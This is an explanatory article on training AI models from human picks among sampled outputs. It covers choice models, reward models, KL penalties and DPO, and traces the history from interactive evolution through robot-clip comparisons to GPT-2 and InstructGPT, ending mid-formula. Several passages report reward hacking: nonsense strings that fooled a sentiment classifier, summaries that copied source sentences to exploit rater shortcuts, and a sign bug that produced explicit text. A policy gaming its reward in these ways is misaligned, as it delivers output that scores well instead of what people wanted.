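# Training AI models on human choices among their sampled outputs

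## What training on a person's choice among samples involves

To train an AI model on human choices, developers have the model produce several outputs for the same task and ask a person to pick the best one. A training algorithm then uses the pick to change which outputs the model tends to produce. For example, a language model writes four summaries of a post from an online forum, and someone reads the post and selects the best summary. After thousands of such selections, an algorithm updates the model, and its next summaries should look more like the ones people picked. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this method at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed four texts at a time because reading the post takes effort, and a single reading can serve several comparisons.

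The same terms apply whether the output is a text, an image, a robot's movement or a software agent's sequence of actions. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete sampled run of the model. The *policy* is the model being trained, a rule that gives every possible output a probability. The *candidate set* is the K rollouts shown to the person, and the *rater* is that person, who may be a paid labeller, a researcher or an ordinary user. A policy can write four different summaries of one post because it draws each word at random from a range of plausible ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could end with "right", "around" or "back".

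Many methods add a second model, the *reward model*. It assigns each rollout a number, the reward, and training adjusts it until its numbers predict which rollout a rater would choose.

### From a pick to a probability

A single pick is weak evidence. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous, and a rater who picks summary A today may pick B tomorrow. Training methods therefore treat the pick as a chance event whose odds depend on the rewards. The usual assumption is the *Luce choice rule*, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce:

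P(pick i) = exp(β rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β rⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of candidate i, and the sum runs over the whole candidate set. The number β (beta) is the *rationality parameter*, which measures how reliably the rater picks the candidate with the higher reward. With only two candidates the rule reduces to the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

P(pick 1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r₁ − r₂)))

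The predicted probability that a person prefers one sample to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose the four summaries have the invented rewards in the table below.

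| Summary | Reward | Chance of a pick at β = 2 | Chance of a pick at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 83.1% | 40.9% |
| B | 1.0 | 11.2% | 24.8% |
| C | 0.5 | 4.1% | 19.3% |
| D | 0.0 | 1.5% | 15.0% |

At β = 2 the numerator for A is exp(4), or about 54.6, and the four numerators add up to about 65.7, which gives 83.1%. A rater with β = 0.5 ranks the summaries in the same order but picks the worst one about one time in seven. At β = 0 every summary has a 25% chance. In the limit as β grows without bound, the rater always picks A. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the pick then amounts to a set of inequalities requiring the chosen candidate's reward to be at least as high as every other candidate's.

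Jeon and colleagues derive the Luce rule by assuming only that the rater's picks fall, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The rule is the maximum-entropy distribution under that constraint, meaning that it builds in no further assumption about the rater. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

Adding the same constant to all four rewards leaves the percentages unchanged, so a pick does not show whether all four summaries are bad. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states that adding a constant has no effect in the whole family of such models. Doubling every reward and halving β also leaves the percentages unchanged. Researchers working on language models commonly leave β out of the formula, which fixes it at 1, so the size of the rewards also reflects how reliable the rater is.

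The rule also makes the odds between two candidates independent of what else is in the set, which is more questionable. At β = 2, the odds of A against B are about 7.4 to 1, with or without C and D. If an exact copy of A is added to the set, B's predicted chance drops from 11.2% to 6.1%, although a rater who liked B best would presumably still pick it. This is a real weakness because samples from one policy often resemble each other.

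The rule also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the reward gap is very large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people misclick and lose attention even when the answer is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which leaves at least a 5% chance of picking the worse of two clips.

### Three uses of a pick

The longest-established way to train a language model on these choices is to fit a reward model to them and then optimise the policy against it. For each candidate set, the reward model's loss is −log P(pick), where P(pick) is the probability that the Luce rule gives to the rater's choice. With the rewards in the table and β = 1, the loss is 0.55 if the rater picks A and 2.55 if the rater picks D, so a less probable pick forces a larger correction to the rewards. Reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that make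 high-reward outputs more likely, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. This second stage needs no rater, so it can use many more texts than people have labelled. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for a reward model, but trained the policy on two million sampled texts.

A simpler method, *winner-only training*, trains the policy to imitate the chosen summary as if an expert had written it. This raises the summary's probability under the policy. The method discards the other three summaries and needs no reward model or reinforcement learning.

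The remaining use skips the separate reward model and trains the model directly to raise the probability of the chosen candidate relative to the unchosen ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, which is for pairs. *STAIF* (2026) applies the same idea to one chosen candidate against several unchosen ones by putting DPO's scores into the Luce rule.

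### Why a KL penalty usually comes with it

A policy trained to maximize reward without any other constraint can produce nonsense that scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated this with an automatic sentiment classifier in place of human raters. They trained a policy to continue passages from novels in a positive tone. Without a constraint, the policy produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" whatever the passage was about, and the classifier rated these as 99.97% positive.

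The standard remedy is a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the same policy before training. For a task x and an output y, reinforcement learning then maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The second term grows when the policy favours an output that the starting policy would rarely produce. Its average over the policy's own outputs is λ times the KL divergence. Many papers write β for λ, but this weight is unrelated to the rater's reliability.

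The penalty has several purposes. A reward model learns from picks among texts that a particular policy wrote, and its scores become unreliable for texts of a very different kind. In *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert calls the result *over-optimisation*, meaning that the model learns too much from a given reward and performs worse outside the cases it trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-reward answer. Ziegler and colleagues made the penalty part of the task definition in their story-continuation tasks, where they asked raters to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

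The best possible policy under the penalty has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that A, B, C and D were the only possible summaries and that the starting policy wrote them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. With the rewards from the table and λ = 0.5, the best policy writes A 67% of the time and D 5%. With a heavier penalty, λ = 2, A rises only to 20% and D is still the most frequent summary at 29%. A summary that the starting policy would never write stays at zero under any λ.

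DPO comes from solving this formula for the reward, which gives r = λ log(π*/π₀) + λ log Z(x). The awkward quantity Z(x) is the same for every candidate in the set. Since a constant added to all rewards has no effect on the choice rule, it drops out, and the policy can stand in for its own reward model. For a chosen output y₁ and an unchosen output y₂, the loss is

−log σ( λ log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − λ log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)] )

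where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round produce the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, part of a course based on the textbook, that developers now tend to use a small, fixed penalty weight λ, and that many drop the penalty when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, have no penalty term. Lambert explains that automatic checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. This doesn't justify dropping the penalty when the reward comes from human picks, because the policy can still exploit the reward model's errors.

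### Choosing, demonstrating, scoring and correcting

Besides choosing from a set of summaries, a person could show a model what they want by writing an ideal summary, scoring each summary out of ten, or correcting a faulty one.

The main argument for having people choose rather than demonstrate is that they can recognise good work they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues had in mind robots with many joints and a very non-human shape, which nobody can steer through a backflip by hand. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, makes the same point about text, where recognising a good answer is far easier than writing one. When a person can demonstrate, though, the demonstration may carry more information. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from the unstated set of everything the person could have done. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. If a rater sees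 two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one around the rug, the choice shows that the robot should avoid the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstrated path around the rug also shows that the goal matters, because the person could have walked somewhere else. However, the trainer must guess what the alternatives were, and a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward.

Ziegler and colleagues tried asking raters for scores out of ten instead of choices, because a score also conveys how good a summary is, but they abandoned the method. Careful raters used the scale differently from one another, and raters' standards shifted as the policy improved. When most scores were 7 or 8, a lazy rater could also pass quality control by giving the same scores. Comparisons avoid some of these problems because they don't require a fixed scale. Some developers ask raters how much better one answer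 is than another, but according to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone reduces that judgment to chosen or rejected before training and stores any ratings separately.

Unlike a choice among candidates, a correction can introduce something that none of them contained, such as the date that all four summaries left out. The chosen candidate is better than the alternatives, but it may still be wrong. Lambert notes that a model can learn from a set in which every answer is incorrect, provided the rater labels it well. Corrections have their own difficulty, which is most obvious in robotics. If a person pushes a robot's arm aside at one moment, the learning method must determine how that push should alter the rest of the movement before it can infer anything about the reward.

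### Choices that train a model and choices that do not

Much current training also uses samples labeled as chosen or rejected, but no person does the labeling. A developer can sample several solutions to a mathematics problem and have a program mark the correct ones as chosen and the rest as rejected. The same works for instructions that code can check, such as "respond in all lowercase". The formulas above apply equally to these labels, but the labels come from a rule that someone wrote in advance. Human choices are most useful where nobody can write such a rule, as with the clarity of an explanation or the tone of a reply.

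Conversely, people often choose among outputs without training a model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can generate several responses to one task so that the user can pick the best approach, according to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on the company's forum. The pick immediately determines which code the user keeps. Google sometimes shows users of its AI Studio two responses side by side and asks which they prefer. It says it does this to learn which outputs people find most helpful. A company can use such votes to compare models without using the votes for training. Lambert writes that whether companies train on users' choices differs between applications, and that the companies behind image generators such as Midjourney, which shows several pictures for each request, do train on them.

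Whether a company can train on a user's choice depends partly on the type of account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on content from individual users of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' content by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar default for commercial products, with an exception for customers who send feedback, for example through the thumbs-up button.

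## From bred pictures to compared robot clips, 1986 to 2017

People steered computer programs by picking among their outputs long before language models. The earliest systems used *interactive evolution*. A program draws a set of pictures, a person picks the ones they like, and the program breeds the next set by mixing and randomly altering the instructions behind those pictures. These systems have no reward model, so the person's picks directly decide which candidates the program breeds from.

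Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on such systems and traced them to the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose 1986 program bred "biomorphs". A biomorph is a branching line drawing whose genes set the number and angles of the branches. Dawkins chose a drawing, let the program mutate its genes, and chose again. After many rounds, insect-like shapes appeared. In the early 1990s the artist Karl Sims applied the idea to images generated by formulas that turn each pixel's position into a colour, with breeding changing the formulas.

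### One generation in Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that opened to the public in August 2007, let anyone breed pictures in a web browser. Secretan, Beato and colleagues introduced it in *Picbreeder* (2008), and their longer article of 2011, which has the same main title, describes it in detail. Each picture comes from a small network of simple functions, such as sine waves and bell curves. For every pixel, the network takes the position and the distance from the centre of the picture, and computes a hue, a saturation and a brightness. One generation has four steps:

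1. The program draws 15 pictures from 15 networks. If the user starts from scratch, the first networks are random.
2. The user selects between one and 14 of the pictures.
3. The program mates and mutates the selected networks. Some mutations add a function or a connection, so the pictures can become more intricate over time. A slider controls how strongly the offspring differ from their parents.
4. The offspring replace the old pictures, and the user picks again. A user who likes none of them can ask for a different set or return to an earlier generation.

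Secretan and colleagues also bred pictures with random selections, for a similar number of generations, to see what the process produces without a person's judgment. The results had the symmetry and repetition that the functions supply, but they didn't look like anything familiar. Users of the site bred recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. This comparison relies on example pictures, not a measured experiment, but it suggests that the recognisable images were mostly due to the users' choices.

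In Picbreeder, users' choices only determine which pictures become parents of the next generation. The system doesn't build a model of what its users like, so someone has to look at every new generation.

### User fatigue and small populations

Takagi calls human fatigue the biggest remaining problem of interactive evolution. A person can usually manage at most 10 or 20 generations. Each generation is also small, because the candidates must fit on one screen. At 15 pictures a generation, a user who stops after 20 generations has seen 300 pictures. People mostly have to judge sounds or films one after another, so the limit there is how many they can remember. Evolutionary algorithms normally rely on large populations and many generations, so these limits make the search slower and worse.

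Two things make the problem less severe than it sounds. A person looking for a pleasing picture doesn't need the best one, only one they can't tell apart from it. Evolutionary search also tolerated inconsistent judgments fairly well in simulations that used measured fluctuations in people's ratings.

Researchers tried to make each judgment easier. Rating candidates on five or seven levels instead of 100 significantly reduced fatigue in user tests. In simulations, the coarser scale harmed the search only after several tens or hundreds of generations, which few users would reach. Picking the good candidates is less tiring than rating them all, but it gives the algorithm less information. Another approach is a knockout tournament in which users compare films in pairs. This takes n − 1 comparisons for n candidates, and only the winner's rank is reliable.

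Sharing the work among many people has its own difficulties. The Living Image Project, a website that ran from 2006 to 2007, collected 300 votes before it produced each new generation. Secretan and colleagues report that it had reached only 25 generations after 14 months and 8,346 votes, and that voters with different goals had no way to coordinate. Picbreeder instead let anyone take a published picture and continue breeding it on a separate branch. The average published picture went through about 151 generations in total, about 20 of them in its last user's session and the rest under earlier users.

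Secretan and colleagues report that only 1.97% of the 763 top-rated pictures took 20 generations or fewer, and conclude that a single user would have been unlikely to produce the rest. Branching clearly made longer searches possible, but the figure is weaker evidence for their value than it looks, because longer searches didn't reliably produce better-liked pictures. Top-rated pictures had an average of 154 generations behind them, hardly more than the site's overall average, and the correlation between a picture's generations and its rating was only 0.088.

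A different remedy was to predict the person's judgment. One system that Takagi describes estimated the user's rating of a new candidate from its distance to candidates the user had already rated. It scored 200 candidates this way and showed the user only the best 10. In another system, a person trained a robot to avoid obstacles, shining a light on its sensors whenever it misbehaved. The system built a model of the person's preferences from these signals, and evolution then continued with the model in the person's place.

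These predictors resembled later reward models, but they had serious weaknesses. A plain distance measure treats all features alike, although the eyebrows and mouth affect the impression of a face much more than the hair does. People also rate candidates relative to others in the same generation, so old and new ratings may not be comparable. One method that arranged candidates by predicted rating did well in simulation, but tests with users showed no significant reduction in fatigue.

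### Ranking whole robot runs

Around 2011, robotics researchers began to use the learned estimate of a person's preferences to train policies. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind. A person can hardly demonstrate what one robot in a swarm should do, and a reward for that robot is hard to write when the goal concerns the whole swarm. But the person can watch two runs and tell which is better.

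Their method repeats four steps. The robot runs a new policy, and the expert ranks that run against the earlier ones. A learning algorithm fits a score to the ranking. A search algorithm uses the score to find a promising policy for the robot to run next.

The score depends on what the robot did, not on the internal numbers of its policy, because a tiny change in those numbers can completely change the behaviour. A clustering algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into typical situations. Each run u then becomes a list of the fractions of time that the robot spent in each situation, and its score is a weighted sum, J(u) = w · u. To find the weights w, the algorithm solves

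minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to w · uᵢ − w · uⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

with one constraint for every pair in which the expert ranked run i above run j. In words, the preferred run should score at least one point more. The slack ξᵢⱼ allows exceptions, and the constant C sets their price.

Suppose there are only two situations, "near a wall" and "in the open". In run 1 the robot spends 80% of its time near a wall, and in run 2 only 30%. If the expert prefers run 2 and the penalty for violating a ranking is very large, the solution is w = (−1, 1). Run 1 then scores −0.6 and run 2 scores 0.4. A new run with 10% of its time near a wall would score 0.8, although the expert has never seen it. The Luce rule would give the expert some chance of preferring run 1. This formula includes no such probability and instead treats a ranking that contradicts the others as a violation to keep small.

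In the main experiment, a simulated robot with eight infra-red sensors had to cross a maze. Between questions to the expert, the search algorithm tried 70 candidate policies and used the learned score, plus a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, to choose which one to show. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a version that searched with the expert's preferences alone, without a learned score. Counting demonstrations slightly understates the expert's work, since placing a new run in a ranking of 38 others can take several comparisons.

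In these experiments, a program did all the ranking in place of a human expert. It preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The results therefore show how much a learned score helps when the judgments are consistent, but not how long a person would take to judge the runs or how often they would make mistakes.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced the expert's task to a comparison between the new run and the best one so far. They also changed how the algorithm decides which run to show. Many different weights w may fit the expert's answers up to that point, so the algorithm looks for the run u with the highest *expected utility of selection*:

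EUS(u) = average over plausible w of max( w · u, w · u_best )

EUS uses the maximum because the expert will keep whichever run is better. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and the best run so far scores 0.5 under both. A new run that scores 0.6 under both has an EUS of 0.6. Another that scores 1.0 under one set and 0 under the other has an EUS of (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The algorithm shows the expert the second run, even though its average score is lower, because the expert can keep the earlier run if the new one is worse. Computing the exact average is impractical with many situations, so *APRIL* uses an approximation.

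The method needed about 15 comparisons on each of two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. By then it had caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only seven rounds on the first problem and two on the second, but someone had to supply a good demonstration at the start. A program again stood in for the expert. The group's later work moved closer to real use. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* includes tests on a physical robot, and *Interactive Robot Education* addresses the expert's mistakes and lack of interest.

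Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) also learned from comparisons between robot trajectories, but used shorter pieces of behaviour. According to Christiano and colleagues, who adopted a very similar form of question, Wilson's group assumed that the person has an unknown target policy in mind and that the reward measures the distance to it. Each choice between two trajectories is then evidence about the target policy. The method also required setting the system to any chosen state before a clip began, and the group never tested it with real human feedback.

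### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, with real people as raters. The raters compared clips of one to two seconds because the researchers estimated that comparing whole trajectories, as Akrour's group did, would take about ten times as much human time per comparison.

The system trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, through three processes that run at the same time:

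1. The policy acts in a simulated environment or game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The first process sends trajectories to the second, the second sends comparisons to the third, and the third returns the updated reward model to the first, while the policy keeps running without waiting for new comparisons.

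The reward model assigns a reward r(o, a) to each moment of a clip, given what the agent observes (o) and does (a). A clip's total is the sum of these rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two clips' totals into P(1 over 2), the chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2.

Raters never say which moment in a clip they liked. But the same kinds of moment appear in many clips, and the model can predict the raters' choices well only if it learns which kinds lead them to prefer a clip. It can then score any moment of any later trajectory, including those no person sees.

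A rater can prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they can't be compared. The system stores each answer as a pair of weights, μ(1) and μ(2). A preference for clip 1 becomes (1, 0), and a tie becomes (½, ½). It leaves out pairs that the rater could not compare. The loss, summed over all stored pairs, is

−Σ [ μ(1) log P(1 over 2) + μ(2) log P(2 over 1) ]

A tie pulls the two totals towards each other, since its loss is lowest when both probabilities are one half.

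The assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time changes the probability to 0.9 P + 0.05. If clip 1 has a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1, the probability falls only from 73.1% to 70.8%. The adjustment matters more when the gap is large. Suppose clip 1 is ahead by 10 points and the rater accidentally clicks on clip 2. Without the adjustment, the loss is about 10, and this one mistake would have a large effect on the reward model. With it, the loss is about 3, which is also the most that the loss on any single answer can be.

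To decide which pairs to show, the system trains several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used three in most experiments, according to a longer version of the paper. The system draws ten times as many pairs as the person will see, has each model predict the person's choice, and shows the pairs on which the predictions vary most. A pair is a good candidate if the three models give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being chosen, but not if all three give it 50%, because then they all rate the clips about equal.

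In many standard environments, the episode ends when a robot falls over or a player dies, which gives the agent information about the task even without a reward. The researchers also removed these signals so that human feedback was the agent's only guidance.

### Results with real raters

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had read one or two sentences about the task. They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The table lists the experiments with human feedback.

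| Task | Comparisons | Raters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Contractors on six tasks, a researcher on two | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Substantial learning on most games, with large differences between them |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Researchers | Repeated backflips with upright landings, after less than an hour |
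| Running on one leg, by a two-legged robot | 800 | Researchers | Success in under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Researchers | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

The last three tasks had no reward function, which is the situation the method was designed for. Their results are the least controlled, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by watching.

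For the standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with *synthetic* ones, which a program computed from the task's true reward. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones. On most Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones, or slightly better. To explain why human comparisons were often less useful, the researchers suggest that raters made errors, that contractors working on the same game judged differently, and that an uneven pace of work concentrated the labels in a few stages of training. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

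Human judgment sometimes beat the official reward. In Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent acting at random hardly ever manages. Raters preferred any clip in which the agent came closer to overtaking, which gave it something to learn from much earlier. Raters were also told to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright, and their answers worked significantly better than the synthetic ones. But in Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Short clips of that game can be confusing, so the raters may not have been able to tell which was better.

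### Clip length, query choice and scores

The researchers then changed or removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. They used 700 synthetic answers per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. These tests measure how much the algorithm gains from an answer, but measuring the effort a person spends giving one requires separate observations of the raters.

Selecting pairs by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than selecting them at random. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation, since disagreement between models doesn't measure how much an answer would improve the policy. They suggest choosing pairs by the expected value of the answer, as *APRIL* had tried to do.

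Clip length had a clearer effect. On the robotics tasks, the model learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from comparisons of clips, so matching the results with single frames would have required significantly more comparisons. With longer clips, the model learned more per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on how much longer raters take to judge longer clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people need a while just to understand the situation in a very short clip, so cutting clips below one or two seconds saved almost no time. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length. They aimed for the shortest clip length at which this was true.

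They also tested whether scores would work better than comparisons. The program gave the reward model the true total reward of each clip, which is more exact than any score a person could give. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied greatly in size. This makes the exact number hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the right order. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better.

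### Why one pick per generation was no longer necessary

In interactive evolution, a person has to judge every generation, so a longer search requires more work from them, and the search stops if they stop. Deep reinforcement learning would be impossible this way, because a policy may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a person would have to judge all of it.

A reward model breaks this link because it scores every step of the policy's training without a new answer from the person. The number of answers needed then depends on how hard it is to learn what the person wants, rather than on how long the policy takes to learn the task. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers estimate that the reward model cut the experience a person had to judge by a factor of roughly 1,000.

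The predictors in Takagi's survey had the same purpose, but this one succeeded on harder tasks, probably for two reasons. First, a neural network can learn which features matter to the rater, whereas a plain distance measure weights them all equally. Second, the rater sees both clips of a pair together, so the answer doesn't depend on a rating scale that shifts from one generation to the next.

The savings brought the cost of human labour close to that of computing. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, for five hours at the US minimum wage, and a day's computing about $25. Halving the number of comparisons again would have saved only about $18.

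People still had to compare clips throughout the policy's training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained policy and captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The normal method avoids this by spreading the comparisons over the whole run. It requests many at the beginning, when the reward model is untrained, and then lowers the rate in inverse proportion to the training steps completed, so that raters answer about half as many questions per step at step two million as at step one million.

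## Picking the best of several texts, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language by training GPT-2, one of the company's early language models, on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a novel, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical detail. The other two were to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

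A rater read each passage, post or article once and picked the best of four outputs. A Reddit post could be up to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and a summary up to 75, so picking among four summaries meant reading at most 800 tokens. Judging four summaries as two pairs, each with its own post, could mean reading 1,300.

### Training on four-way picks

The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2, because it has to understand the texts that it scores. The researchers gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it with the loss from the first section, −log P(pick). For a passage x and a pick y_b from four texts, this is

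loss = −log( exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)) )

The sum is over all four texts. Each round of training used each pick only once, to keep the reward model from memorising them.

The next stage trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward was the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

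A fixed penalty weight λ made runs hard to compare, because two runs that differed only in their random seed could end up at quite different distances from the starting policy. In the style tasks, the researchers therefore set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted λ during training:

λ_new = λ (1 + 0.1 e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the policy has drifted 20% too far, λ rises by 2%, and it keeps rising until the policy moves back. The target for happy continuations was a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). At that target, a typical continuation was about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the trained policy as under the starting one. Over 24 tokens, this amounts to a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

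The style tasks needed few picks. After the model had trained on 5,000 of them, three raters compared its outputs with the untuned model's for each of 1,024 new passages. The majority preferred the trained model's output 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. Training on 20,000 picks gave almost the same results. GPT-2 had probably already learned to tell happy text from sad, so the picks only had to show which kind to produce.

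Human picks also worked better than an automatic substitute. The researchers trained another policy on the scores of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. For 77% of passages, raters preferred the policy trained on human picks.

### Summaries, and picks collected during training

Summaries took up to 60,000 picks. For the style tasks, it had been enough to collect all the picks *offline*, on texts that the untuned model wrote before training began. For summaries, the researchers mostly collected them *online*, meaning that raters kept judging new texts as the policy changed, much as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments with clips. The number of picks required before training episode n was

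l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

where N₀ is the number collected at the start, N the final number and T the total of two million episodes. Halfway through training, raters had supplied three quarters of the picks still due after the start. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

The table gives the share of texts on which most raters preferred the model trained on 60,000 online picks.

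| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| A model trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The same method with 60,000 offline picks | 64% | 65% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Online collection seems to have helped, though it is hard to say how much. Ziegler and colleagues put its advantage on Reddit posts at 71% in their introduction and at 64% in their detailed results. Differences between training runs also make the comparison less reliable. The model trained on 60,000 picks beat one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, although more data should not have made the summaries worse.

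Online collection was also hard to run. A bug in the data collection, the reward model or the reinforcement learning could stop all three. By the time a quality check identified a careless rater, some of that person's picks had already been used in training. The researchers planned to work in batches in future: collect picks, train a reward model, train the policy against it, and only then collect picks on the new policy's texts.

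### Why the summaries were copies

Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, and preferred the first three sentences of the source to either. These results are suspicious. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because they were selective about what they copied. When summarizing Reddit posts, the model began with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time if the post opened with a greeting or filler such as "hello" or "so". The model may not have learned this from raters, since the untuned model skipped greetings too.

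The researchers offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told raters to penalise summaries containing information not in the text, but not to penalise copying. A sentence copied whole from an article is usually accurate, whereas GPT-2 often swapped names or merged unrelated facts when it paraphrased. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained on human-written summaries.

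Accuracy only partly explains why raters preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. The researchers suspect that some raters took a shortcut. Checking whether a summary's sentences appear in the post takes a few seconds, while judging whether it covers the main points requires reading the whole post carefully. If enough raters pick the summary whose words they can find in the source, the reward model learns to score copied sentences highly, and PPO then trains the summarisation model to produce more of them. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from the raters' preferences and not from watching them work. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, reports that Stiennon and colleagues later blamed low-quality feedback for problems in this summarisation work.

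The shortcut also makes the percentages in the table less impressive. Raters from the same company made both the training choices and the final comparisons, so a habit that distorted the reward model would also have raised the language model's measured success. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged this and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

A bug introduced during the project showed how closely a policy can follow its reward, even when the reward is wrong. The bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Raters had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English, regardless of the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

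### Rankings in InstructGPT

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on comparisons between two texts. OpenAI then returned to larger sets of texts for InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how, to collect comparisons faster, they had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst instead of only picking the best.

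A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because every response is either above or below every other. If a rater ranks four summaries in the order A, B, C, D, the pairs are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs. Picking one response from nine gives only eight pairs, one for each response not chosen.

The researchers first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together and trained on them as separate data points. The reward model overfitted after a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass updates the reward model on the same response eight times, which is enough for the model to start memorising.

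They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs,

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

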